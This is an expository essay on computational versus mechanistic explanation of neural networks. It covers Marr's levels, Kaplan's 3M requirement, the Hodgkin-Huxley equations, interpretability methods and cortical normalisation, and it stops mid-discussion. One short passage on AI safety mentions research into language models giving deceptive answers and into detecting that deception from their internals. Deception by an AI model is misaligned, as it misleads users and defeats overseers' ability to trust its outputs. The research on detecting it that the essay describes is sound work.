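# Computational and mechanistic explanation of neural network behaviour

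## Two ways to explain what a network does

Computational and mechanistic explanations are two ways to explain the behaviour of a neural network, biological or artificial. A computational explanation describes the operation the network performs, or the problem that operation solves, without describing the parts that carry it out. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts, what each does and how they fit together, and shows how they produce the behaviour. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether a computational explanation can succeed without a mechanistic one. The question now also matters to people who study artificial networks, many of whom want to predict what an AI system will do.

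### Units, features and circuits

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation. The unit computes this number by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by a weight (a number attached to the connection), adding up the products and applying a fixed non-linear rule to the sum. One common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs come close to what the designers want. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand.

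A much smaller example network has two inputs, the brightness *a* of one pixel and the brightness *b* of the pixel to its right, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Two units, L and R, lie between the inputs and the output. L has a weight of +1 on *a* and −1 on *b*, and its activation is *a* − *b* when the left pixel is brighter and zero otherwise. R has the weights reversed. The output unit adds L and R. For the pair (7, 3), L is 4, R is 0 and the output is 4. For (3, 7), L is 0, R is 4 and the output is still 4. The network computes the absolute difference in brightness, |*a* − *b*|, which is a crude measure of whether an edge runs between the two pixels.

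L stands for how much brighter the left side is. A feature is a pattern of activation inside a network that stands for some property of the input or the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use the word for both the pattern and the property it stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. From here on, it means the pattern. A feature in the edge network is a single unit, but in large networks it often is not. Many researchers now suspect that features are spread across many units, as nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations.

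A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together produce a given behaviour. L, R and their connections make up the edge circuit, which here is the whole network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, look for circuits in trained networks. Much of their evidence comes from changing something inside a network and observing the output. Ablation disables a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Steering shifts the activations in a chosen direction. Activation patching, or interchange intervention, copies an activation recorded on one input into a run on another input.

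Copying the value of L from the run on (7, 3) into a run on (5, 5), where there is no edge, raises the output from 0 to 4. So L carries the information about left-bright edges, and the output unit uses it. But patching can also put the network in a state that no pair of pixels could produce. Copying the same value into a run on (3, 7) leaves L and R both at 4 and gives an output of 8, even though *a* cannot exceed *b* while *b* exceeds *a*. This result tells us about the wiring, but it is poor evidence about anything the network would do without patching.

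### Marr's three levels

Most of the vocabulary for comparing kinds of explanation comes from David Marr, who worked on vision in the 1970s. In *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, Zednik calls Marr's account the most influential in that field and says that scientists answer different questions at each of its levels.

Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. The highest level of explanation, the computational level, covers what the machine does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each, and returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets these conditions, and none of them depends on how the machine works inside. The next level down covers representation and algorithm.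 The register may hold prices as decimal or binary digits, and with decimal digits it can add the rightmost pair, carry when the sum passes nine, and move left. The lowest level covers the physical parts, which are cogs in an old register and transistors in a new one. A child adding on paper may well follow the same algorithm as a register made of cogs.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, and that some phenomena belong to one level more than to the others. Explaining an afterimage, such as the spot that lingers after you stare at a light bulb, requires facts about the physical machinery of sight. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two depths. Some neural circuit with two stable states must underlie the flipping, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the drawing's two equally plausible three-dimensional readings. Bechtel and Shagrir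 (2015) likewise give each level its own contribution: the algorithm shows how a mechanism encodes information about its surroundings, while the neural details show the limits it works under.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply Marr's levels to artificial networks, placing units, layers and circuits at the lowest level as the counterparts of nerve cells. This placement needs some care, because a unit is only a number in a program that could run on many kinds of chip. A high level also need not describe a large object. Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, notes that neuroscientists treat a single nerve cell sometimes as an intricate biological machine and sometimes as a miniature computer, and concludes that Marr's hierarchy, at least as people often read it, does not match the division between computation and mechanism.

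### Two senses of "computational"

Marr's highest level covers both what a system computes and why, but later authors have tended to keep only one of these. Levenstein, Alvarez et al. (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, take the computational level to be a statement of a process's goal. He et al. describe a cash register at that level just by saying that it performs addition, and their example of a computational claim about a language model is that it can complete sentences grammatically. Someone who says that a network "has a computational explanation" could therefore mean an explanation of what it computes or of why it does so.

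Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, find a similar problem among philosophers. Most interpreters take Marr's computational level to specify a task, such as finding the edges in an image. Frances Egan takes it to specify only a mathematical function, regardless of whether the inputs represent light. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver take it to be an incomplete description of a mechanism. Shagrir and Bechtel think that all of these readings leave out why the system computes what it does.

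Their main example is stereo vision. To judge depth, the brain has to pair each spot in the left eye's image with the spot in the right eye's image that comes from the same object. With four spots in each eye, there are 16 possible pairs, of which 4 are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system computes a pairing with two properties: no spot gets more than one partner, and the offset between partners varies smoothly across almost all of the image. These properties specify precisely what the system computes, but the pairing they describe is correct because of facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in one place at a time, and matter comes in lumps whose surfaces are mostly smooth. In a world of spiky objects, we would have no reason to expect the same function, run on the same cells, to find the right partners. We can therefore know exactly which function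 a system computes without knowing why computing it is useful.

The operations at the centre of the debate, such as normalisation, make the ambiguity worse. Normalisation divides a unit's response by a quantity that grows with the activity of a pool of units. It does not fit Marr's highest level well, because the equation contains no goal, and Chirimuuta lists half a dozen goals that neuroscientists have proposed for it, from sharpening a cell's tuning to removing redundancy. It does not fit the middle level well either, because the equation defines a function from inputs to outputs but gives no steps for carrying out the division. For someone studying the whole visual system, the division is one step in a longer algorithm, but for someone studying a single cell, it is the function that the cell computes. The number of levels can also vary. An earlier scheme by Marr, in *From Computational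 Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four, including a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

This report uses "computational explanation" for both senses and distinguishes them with two plainer words. "Operation" means what a network computes, such as |*a* − *b*| or division by the activity of a pool. "Problem" means what the operation is useful for, such as finding edges. An explanation is computational if it cites either one without describing the network's parts. References to Marr's level include his name.

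### What an explanation has to answer

We still need a test for when a statement about a network explains anything. Chirimuuta and the mechanists she argues against share one that comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation must do more than give grounds for expecting the outcome. It must also show how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. In his example, an expression for the strength of an electric field applies to the actual arrangement and to a range of others. We will call the questions that such an explanation answers "what-if questions".

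A network's behaviour can depend on many things, so an explanation that answers some what-if questions about it may be useless for others. Levenstein and colleagues sort the problems of neuroscience into *what*, *how* and *why*, and they classify a model only once they know which problem it is meant to solve. Hodgkin and Huxley first described their equations for the nerve impulse, now a classic mechanistic model, as "an empirical description".

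The edge network outputs 4 for the pair (7, 3) because L takes the difference, R stays at zero, and the output unit adds the two. This is a mechanistic explanation, and it also predicts what happens when a part is changed. If L is ablated, the output for (7, 3) drops to 0, while (3, 7) still gives 4. A second network has three units in the middle: the same L, plus A and B, which take one input each with a weight of +1. Its output is 2L − A + B, which matches the first network's output for every pair of brightnesses, but ablating L makes it output −4 for (7, 3). The formula |*a* − *b*| is true of both intact networks and gives the output that either would have produced for a different pair, such as (9, 3), but it doesn't predict either ablation result. Whether the formula is an explanation or only a compact description is part of the dispute.

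A list of units does not explain why the network computes |*a* − *b*|. If training produced the network, the explanation is that the training examples rewarded a measure of edges that ignores which side is brighter, and that brightness in the world tends to change sharply at the boundaries of objects. If the examples had counted only edges with the bright side on the left, training would probably have produced L alone. This explanation depends on the problem the network was trained to solve and, unlike the mechanistic one, assumes that training came close to solving it. Levenstein and colleagues express the same reservation about evolution, whose products can be imperfect. For example, the wiring of the mammalian retina leaves a blind spot that the octopus eye lacks. The task is also not the only influence on a network. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also names architecture,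 starting weights, training method, data and scale.

Suppose a laboratory trains a hundred networks from different random starting weights, and all of them end up computing |*a* − *b*|, some with L and R, others with L, A and B. L and R can't explain why the networks behave alike, because some of the networks have no R. The shared task does explain it, because different starting weights would have changed the circuits but not the behaviour, whereas a different task would have changed the behaviour of all hundred. Chirimuuta gives a similar explanation for the brain, where normalisation occurs in many regions whose underlying biology differs. But if the hundred networks were copies of one original, each trained a little further, they might well behave alike because they had inherited the same circuit, and the mechanism would then be the explanation. Experiments are needed to tell which explanation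 holds for a given set of networks.

### The two disputes

Philosophers disagree about whether computational explanations can succeed without describing the mechanism. Chirimuuta argues that some explanations in neuroscience leave out the mechanism on purpose, because the detail would hide what different systems have in common, and still answer what-if questions. Mechanists reply that a model explains only to the extent that its variables match parts of the mechanism. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects the inference that, because many circuits can perform an operation, knowing the circuits explains little. Brun takes a middle position in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, arguing that many but not all accounts of computational explanation can meet the criteria for causal explanation.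 Woodward also discusses the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic explanation in *Explanation in Neurobiology*.

The other dispute is whether claims about an AI system's safety can rest on computational explanations. He and colleagues work through the case of deception. A researcher can study what deceptive answers achieve within a model's overall behaviour and when the model gives them. Or the researcher can look for the steps by which the model represents the truth and an intention to mislead, or for the units and layers that carry out those steps. In 2024 He and colleagues judged that interpretability research had concentrated on units and circuits and had explored function relatively little. Williams and colleagues still count detecting deception from a model's internals among the field's open problems.

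The edge networks illustrate why knowing the circuits can be useful. If both networks receive a faulty reading, *a* = −2 with *b* = 3, the first outputs 5, but the second outputs 3 because its unit A turns the negative number into zero. No test on real brightnesses would have revealed this difference. But these networks have only a handful of weights each, and we cannot wait until someone has read all the weights in a model with hundreds of billions before making a safety claim about it. Some safety claims may not require knowing the circuits at all.

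## Mechanistic explanation and the demand that models match parts

Philosophers known as the new mechanists think an explanation must describe the parts that make a formula such as |*a* − *b*| true, not just state the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* traces the earliest clear statement of their position to *Discovering Complexity*, a 1993 book by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson. The position suits much of biology, where explaining how a muscle contracts, for example, usually means describing its parts and what they do. It is harder to apply to mathematical models, because a variable in an equation may not stand for a part.

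### What a mechanism is

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the best-known definition of a mechanism in 2000. They defined it as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, each with a location, a structure and other properties. The activities are what the parts do, and they take time. Rabiza explains in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026) that a part's function is the role its activities play in the whole.

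A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, is a typical case. An impulse opens calcium channels in the first cell. Calcium flows in and makes small sacs fuse with the cell's outer membrane. The sacs release a chemical into the gap, and the chemical binds to receptors on the next cell. The organisation matters as much as the parts, because no signal would cross if the same receptors were on the wrong side of the gap.

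Each part may itself be a mechanism, as a calcium channel is, but mechanists do not require an explanation to continue down to fundamental physics. For Machamer and his co-authors, it can stop at parts that the field treats as unproblematic, so the stopping point depends partly on the field.

### The 3M requirement

Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, applied this account to mathematical models. Under his model-to-mechanism-mapping (3M) requirement, a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism responsible, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Explanation is therefore a matter of degree, and a model explains a little even if only one of its ten variables corresponds to something in the mechanism. A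 model with no such variables explains nothing, however well it predicts the phenomenon.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, wrote without qualification that in successful explanatory models, the variables correspond to features of the mechanism and the dependencies to causal relations. Taken literally, this disqualifies any model with even one constant that nobody can interpret, which would leave neuroscience with very few explanations. They may not have meant it literally. In a sentence that the philosopher Lauren Ross quotes from the same article, they say that models have explanatory force insofar as they "reveal (however dimly) aspects of the causal structure of a mechanism".

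One of their test cases is a model of finger movements by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz. If you wag your index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and speed up, at some point they slip into a mirror-image pattern. The model describes this with one variable, φ, which measures how far the fingers are out of step. It is 0 for the mirror-image pattern and π for the parallel one, and it changes according to

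dφ/dt = −*p* sin φ − 2*q* sin 2φ

where *p* and *q* are positive constants at any given speed. Close to π, a small deviation changes at a rate of (*p* − 4*q*) times its own size. While *q* is larger than *p*/4, deviations shrink and the parallel pattern holds. If *q* falls relative to *p* as the fingers speed up, there comes a speed at which deviations grow and the pattern collapses. Close to 0 the rate is −(*p* + 4*q*), which is always negative, so the mirror-image pattern survives at any speed.

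The equation predicts the switch, but φ does not stand for a muscle or a nerve cell, and *p* and *q* stand for no known property of either. Under both versions of 3M, the model redescribes the behaviour without explaining it. Woodward's test would give a less strict verdict, because we can use the equation to answer a what-if question about what the fingers would have done at a lower speed. We can't use it to answer others, such as what would happen if a surgeon cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. This is a reason to say that the model explains less than a mechanistic one would, but not obviously that it explains nothing.

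### Mechanism sketches

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler abilities. They might divide remembering a phone number into encoding the digits, storing them and retrieving them. Philosophers call this functional analysis, and many have thought it can succeed without any facts about the brain.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argue instead that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, an incomplete description of a mechanism, with gaps where the parts should be. Anyone who posits a store for digits is committed to the claim that something in the brain holds digits. Only some structures could do that, so facts about structure can show that the analysis is wrong. Once researchers have found the parts that encode, store and retrieve, the analysis becomes part of a full mechanistic explanation.

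The argument establishes that the two kinds of description constrain each other, but it is less convincing as proof that a functional analysis is always missing something. Opening Marr's cash register could refute the claim that it adds. If someone asks why the total bill stays the same when a customer splits the shopping into two piles, though, the answer is that the register adds, and it is hard to see what describing the cogs would contribute.

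The idea of a sketch is still useful as a warning. Craver points out that words like "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide a gap in an explanation, because they seem to describe an activity without specifying it. Much writing about language models has this problem. For example, "the model represents the user's intention" may describe a finding about particular activations, or it may only mean that the model answered well.

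### The nerve impulse

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their equations for the nerve impulse in 1952, after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. They held the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen value and measured the current that flowed. Their main equation adds up the currents:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*<sub>K</sub>*n*⁴(*V* − *E*<sub>K</sub>) − *g*<sub>Na</sub>*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*<sub>Na</sub>) − *g*<sub>L</sub>(*V* − *E*<sub>L</sub>)

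*V* is the voltage, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge and *I* is any current the experimenter adds. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and all other ions. Each *g* is a maximum conductance, meaning how easily the ions could cross if nothing blocked them, and each *E* is the voltage at which the ions would stop flowing. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* run from 0 to 1 and change with voltage at different speeds. A small rise in voltage quickly raises *m*, which lets sodium in, which raises the voltage further. Then *h* falls and shuts off the sodium current, while *n* rises, lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down.

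Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power of *n* because potassium conductance rises slowly at first after a jump in voltage. If *n* climbs steadily from near zero, *n*⁴ stays almost flat before rising steeply. They imagined four charged particles that all had to be in position before potassium could pass, but they had no evidence for such particles and warned that a good fit was not evidence for them. Researchers first recorded currents through single ion channels in the 1970s. Potassium channels turned out to have four subunits around a central pore.

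In 1952, then, part of the model met the 3M requirement. *V*, *C* and the ionic currents corresponded to measurable features of the membrane, but nobody knew whether *n*, *m* and *h* corresponded to anything. Under Kaplan's version of the requirement, we can say that the model partly explained the impulse. Kaplan and Craver's version, read literally, does not allow this. They treated the model as an account of how the impulse might work, which later research had replaced. Other philosophers, including Woodward, rate the model more highly.

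This history also exposes an ambiguity in 3M. A model could be explanatory because its variables in fact correspond to parts, or because there is good evidence that they do. On the first reading, the fourth power of *n* was already explanatory in 1952, though scientists could not yet tell. On the second, the equations became more explanatory over the following decades, even though they stayed the same. Kaplan and Craver ask for a "plausible mapping", which suggests the second reading.

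The what-if test is easier to apply. Halving the sodium outside the fibre lowers *E*<sub>Na</sub> by about 17 millivolts, and the equations predict the weaker impulse that results. They also cover a poison that blocks sodium channels, which amounts to setting *g*<sub>Na</sub> to zero. They do not explain why the poison blocks sodium channels but not potassium channels, which depends on the shape of the channels. Craver has since described the case less strictly in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, written with Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues. They list several models that contribute to explaining the impulse, from models of channel structure to the equations for membrane voltage, and hold that no single one is the whole explanation.

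### Are more details better?

If every variable that matches something real makes a model more explanatory, the best explanation of a nerve impulse would seem to include every ion in the cell. Ross reads Kaplan and Craver as tying a model's explanatory status to how much relevant detail it gives, and Chirimuuta objects that some models explain better because they leave the biology out. Craver denies that he holds the "more details the better" view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. This reply does not quite answer the objection, because it defends omission only as a way to make an explanation easier to handle, while his critics think omission can make the explanation better.

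Some mechanists agree with the critics on this point. Levy and Bechtel, in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that the pattern of causal connections in a mechanism can explain its behaviour without the specifics of its parts. Suppose A switches on B, and C responds only while A and B are both active. B builds up slowly, so a brief pulse from A ends before B is active and C never responds, but a long pulse triggers C. The wiring and the delay explain why the system ignores brief signals. This explanation holds whether A, B and C are genes or nerve cells. It is abstract, but it still refers to parts and the connections between them, so it doesn't support explaining a network by its operation alone.

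Craver and Kaplan replied to the charge in 2020. They hold that we always explain a contrast, why one thing happened rather than another, and that a complete explanation includes all and only the factors relevant to that contrast. So more details are better only if they are relevant. In the edge network, L is relevant to why the pair (7, 3) gives 4 rather than 0, but R is not. Both are relevant to why (7, 3) and (3, 7) give the same output rather than different ones.

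This rules out the idea that every ion belongs in the explanation, but it is harder to apply to levels of detail. L runs on transistors, and breaking them would change the output, so they seem relevant too. A mechanist can answer that the transistors matter only through their effect on L, so they make no difference as long as L keeps its value. But the same reasoning applies one level up. As long as a network computes |*a* − *b*|, its output for (7, 3) is the same whether it uses L and R or L, A and B. If we can leave transistors out of an explanation for this reason, we can sometimes leave out L and R too, leaving a computational explanation.

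### When every weight is visible

In 1952, researchers could not observe the mechanism of the nerve impulse, but in an artificial network they can read every weight, record every activation and change any of them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that mathematics and code specify these networks completely. Physicists and biologists have to worry about whether their models match the material world, but for neural networks, he argues, the limits on prediction come mostly from how hard the systems are to understand.

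Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher's position to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom. Their "straightforward explanation", which exists for every network and every input, is a trace of the forward pass, the full sequence of calculations from input to output. For the edge network and the pair (7, 3), the trace has only three steps, one for each unit, and together they prove that the network outputs 4.

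A large language model also has a trace. A model with 100 billion weights that uses each weight once performs about 100 billion multiplications to produce one word or fragment of a word. Checking one multiplication per second would take more than 3,000 years. This would prove that the model produced that word, but the person checking would probably still not know why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that such traces are rarely good explanations because they are neither concise nor illuminating.

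The trace fully meets the 3M requirement, since every number in it corresponds to something in the network. It is also hard to fault on what-if questions, because anyone who has the weights can change an input or ablate a unit, rerun the network and read off the result. But the trace doesn't show which of its 100 billion steps matter. By Craver and Kaplan's standard of completeness, it contains the explanation, mixed with a vast amount of irrelevant detail. Colaço and colleagues report that Craver and Kaplan also think a model can explain even if people barely understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, tie explanation to understanding and hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains.

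Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard is more useful for predicting what an AI system will do on untried inputs. Getting a prediction from a trace requires running the network, and anyone who can do that does not need the trace. This is not a reason to leave out the parts, since an account of L and R is short and still describes parts.

### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists sometimes hope that enough data about the brain will lead to an explanation of it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this hope in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by analysing a chip as if it were a brain. They simulated all of the roughly 3,500 transistors in the 6502, a 1970s chip that powered early home computers. The chip ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which stood in for an animal's behaviours.

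In their best-known experiment, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Some transistors were necessary for all three games, some for only one, and many for none. The transistors perform simple operations, such as a step in adding two numbers, and one game happens to rely on a particular step that the others do not. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that it had an area dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose switching tracked the brightness of a pixel, though these had no direct role in setting it. They averaged activity across regions of the chip and looked for statistical influence between regions. The analyses revealed plenty of structure, but they did not identify the registers, the arithmetic unit and the clock that synchronizes them, which an engineer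 would include in an explanation of the chip.

The study is strong evidence about methods. Removing a part shows whether a behaviour depends on it, but not what the part does. The choice of behaviours added to this problem. A chip executes instructions, and a game is a long and varied sequence of them, so "starts *Donkey Kong*" was unlikely to be explained by single transistors. Anyone who ablates units in a language model and measures the effect on a broad category such as honesty risks the same problem.

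Jonas and Kording could tell that the methods had failed only because a good mechanistic explanation of the chip already existed, so their study is not evidence against mechanistic explanation. The engineers' account describes parts, activities and organisation at a much coarser level than the transistor. But people designed the 6502 in modules that other people could understand, and nobody did that for a trained network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that interpretability depends on the conjecture that humans can grasp the important concepts inside a network, and they offer no argument for it.

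### Looking for parts in trained networks

Rabiza thinks researchers can find parts of the right size by borrowing a strategy from biology. They decompose the system into components or sub-tasks, localise each sub-task in some component, and recompose what they have learned into a working model. His main example is a 2021 study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of the units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers traced the connections into these units back to the input, sorted the units of the first five convolutional layers into families, and diagrammed how simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines into curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the diagram, and showed both networks the same artificial images. The hand-built curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

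Recomposition is a harder test than ablation. If the researchers had misunderstood what a family of units contributed, the hand-built circuit would probably have failed to detect curves. By contrast, no one could have built a chip from the results of Jonas and Kording's transistor ablations. Even so, a circuit that closely resembles the original on artificial images may behave differently on other images, and detecting curves is only a small part of what InceptionV1 does.

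A single unit in a language model is often a poor candidate for a part, because it may respond to several unrelated things. Rabiza describes how Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this problem in 2023. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the activity of a layer of 512 units as combinations of more than 4,000 features, few of which are active at once. Individual features responded to DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the units.

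The researchers choose how many features the autoencoder learns, and a larger number gives finer features. The 3M requirement says that a model's variables must correspond to the parts of the mechanism, but here the list of parts depends on the number chosen. Neuroscientists rarely face this difficulty so starkly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the method assumes in advance that features are sparse and combine linearly. They argue that features are probably real if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and changing the features has the predicted effects, because such success would otherwise be a miracle. The argument depends on that success, and they concede that some published explanations do worse than others when tested layer by layer.

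Another question is whether a network that exists as numbers in a program has parts at all. Rabiza answers that a description of a network is a mechanism sketch in Piccinini and Craver's sense, because it leaves out the hardware. The label fits badly because a sketch has gaps for later work to fill, and researchers studying how InceptionV1 detects curves don't need the chip's voltages to complete their explanation. Rabiza himself says that the hardware rarely matters, with exceptions such as running a large model on a phone. Researchers do want to fill the gap between the weights, which they have, and an account of what the weights do.

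### What counts as mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition of the field. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, rather than a larger system that contains it.
- It refers only to things that really exist in the network.
- It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- Evidence could show it to be false.

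The third condition excludes explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. Explaining a network by the problem it was trained to solve therefore falls outside the field, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that such explanations are not worthless. The first condition is limiting in practice because people mostly deal with systems that combine a model with search tools, other models or long written reasoning, and an account of the model alone may not explain what the whole system does.

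Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behaviourally faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the network, from explanatorily faithful ones. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it describes match the network's activations at each layer. The formula |*a* − *b*| is behaviourally faithful to both edge networks, but the account that cites L and R is explanatorily faithful only to the one that has an R. Explanatory faithfulness is close to a 3M requirement for artificial networks, and theories of causal abstraction define a match more exactly. It shares the weakness of 3M, because the trace of a forward pass is perfectly faithful. An explanation therefore has to be brief as well as faithful, and how much precision to give up for brevity depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that guaranteeing something about a safety-critical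 system will require much more precision than monitoring or steering one.

### Networks as models of the brain

Mechanists face another form of the mapping question when neuroscientists use an artificial network to explain the visual system. Such networks can predict visual neurons' responses to new images better than older models do. Colaço and colleagues take no position on whether this predictive success amounts to explanation. They argue that the question is badly posed until someone specifies which network features they attribute to the brain. Nobody claims that a layer has as many units as the matching brain area has neurons, so a difference in number is no objection. Some modellers do claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, but an experiment by Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love counts against that claim. When they fed recorded brain activity into a network,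 even activity from early visual areas supported good classification only when it entered at a late layer.

This is a milder demand than the literal 3M requirement. A model has to be accurate about the features that its users attribute to the system, but it can omit the rest or get them wrong. A neuroscientist who claims that a cell divides its input by the activity of its neighbours, without saying how, would then have to show that the cell does perform this division. Whether the claim explains the cell's behaviour or only describes it would depend on what one takes an explanation to be, as Colaço and colleagues say of all such disputes.

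## Normalisation in the brain and the case for a distinct kind of explanation

The best-studied cells that seem to divide their input by the activity of their neighbours are the simple cells of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered them in cats in the late 1950s. A simple cell responds strongly to a small, high-contrast bar, but only if the bar is at the right angle and within the cell's receptive field, the region of the scene where light affects the cell.

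Hubel and Wiesel explained the cell's preferred angle by its inputs, which come from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. Cells there have round receptive fields, and a simple cell that adds up the signals from a row of these cells will have a long, thin receptive field. On this account the simple cell computes a weighted sum, much as L does in the edge network, so an experimenter who has mapped its responses to small spots of light can predict its response to any image.

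These predictions often fail. Some cells prefer vertical bars and do not respond to a horizontal bar on its own. If such a cell only added up its inputs, laying a horizontal bar over a vertical one would not change its response. In experiments, the extra bar weakens the response considerably, an effect called cross-orientation suppression. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1997) note in *Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* that a weighted sum also can't explain why cells respond sooner, and with less gain, at high contrast. Chirimuuta adds that cells in Hubel and Wiesel's model become less selective about angle as contrast rises, whereas real cells stay selective.

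### Division by the pool

Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, kept the weighted sum but let the cells inhibit one another. In a simplified form, the response of cell *i* is

*R*<sub>i</sub> = *E*<sub>i</sub> / (σ² + Σ*E*)

*E*<sub>i</sub> is the cell's drive, which is its own weighted sum. Σ*E* is the total drive of all the cells in a local pool, including cell *i*. The constant σ² determines how strong a stimulus has to be before the response levels off.

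Suppose σ² is 10, and a vertical bar gives our cell a drive of 10 and the rest of the pool none. The response is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. A horizontal bar laid on top leaves the cell's drive at 10 but gives a drive of 10 to a neighbour that prefers horizontal bars. The cell's response falls to 10/(10 + 10 + 10), or about 0.33. The horizontal bar suppresses the cell because it adds to the denominator but not to the numerator.

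The division also preserves the ratios between cells. In the following example, A prefers vertical bars, B prefers bars tilted slightly away from vertical, and C prefers horizontal ones. The constant is still 10.

| Stimulus | Drive to A, B, C | Denominator | Response of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 30, 10, 0 | 50 | 0.60, 0.20, 0 |
| Same bar at ten times the contrast | 300, 100, 0 | 410 | 0.73, 0.24, 0 |
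| First bar with a horizontal bar on top | 30, 10, 50 | 100 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.50 |

A responds three times as strongly as B in every row, because both responses have the same denominator. Later stages of the visual system could therefore read the angle of the bar from this ratio, whatever the contrast. A's response also levels off in the table, rising by only about a fifth when the contrast increases tenfold.

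If the cells subtracted their neighbours' activity instead, the ratios would change. For example, if each cell subtracted a fifth of the pool's total drive from its own, A and B would respond with 22 and 2 to the first bar, and with 12 and 0 once the horizontal bar was on top. The claim that the cells divide is therefore more specific than the claim that they inhibit one another, and experiments can refute it.

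At high contrast the constant hardly matters, and the equation predicts something close to averaging. If a vertical bar gives a cell a drive of 1,000, and a horizontal bar gives a neighbour the same drive, the cell's response drops from 0.99 to 0.50 when both bars are present, about halfway between its responses to each bar alone. *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* (Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, 2023) describes such averaging as typical of visual cortex. It reports that cells in awake mice normalise to varying degrees, with a spread similar to that in cats and macaques.

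### The search for a mechanism

The equation does not specify how a cell could perform the division, so mechanists would probably call it a mechanism sketch. In 1994 Matteo Carandini and Heeger proposed shunting inhibition as the mechanism.

A shunting signal opens channels that let current leak out through the cell's membrane. The change in voltage that an input current *I* produces is *I*/*g*, where *g* is the membrane's total conductance. If *g* has a resting value *g*<sub>0</sub>, and the pool's activity adds *k*Σ*E* to it, the voltage change is

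*V* = *I* / (*g*<sub>0</sub> + *k*Σ*E*)

This has the same form as Heeger's equation. It would also have satisfied the 3M requirement, because the constant would correspond to the resting conductance and the pool term to channels that neighbouring neurons open.

Chirimuuta recounts that the proposal fitted some recordings made outside cells but not measurements from inside them. Shunting inhibition in the cortex depends on GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, so a drug that blocks GABA should have abolished cross-orientation suppression, but it did not. In 1997, Gary Holt and Christof Koch also argued on theoretical grounds that shunting divides a cell's voltage but not its firing rate. Carandini and Heeger had already suggested that normalisation might work by changing how responsive a cell is to excitation, and in 2002 they and Walter Senn proposed that excitatory synapses weaken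 under heavy use.

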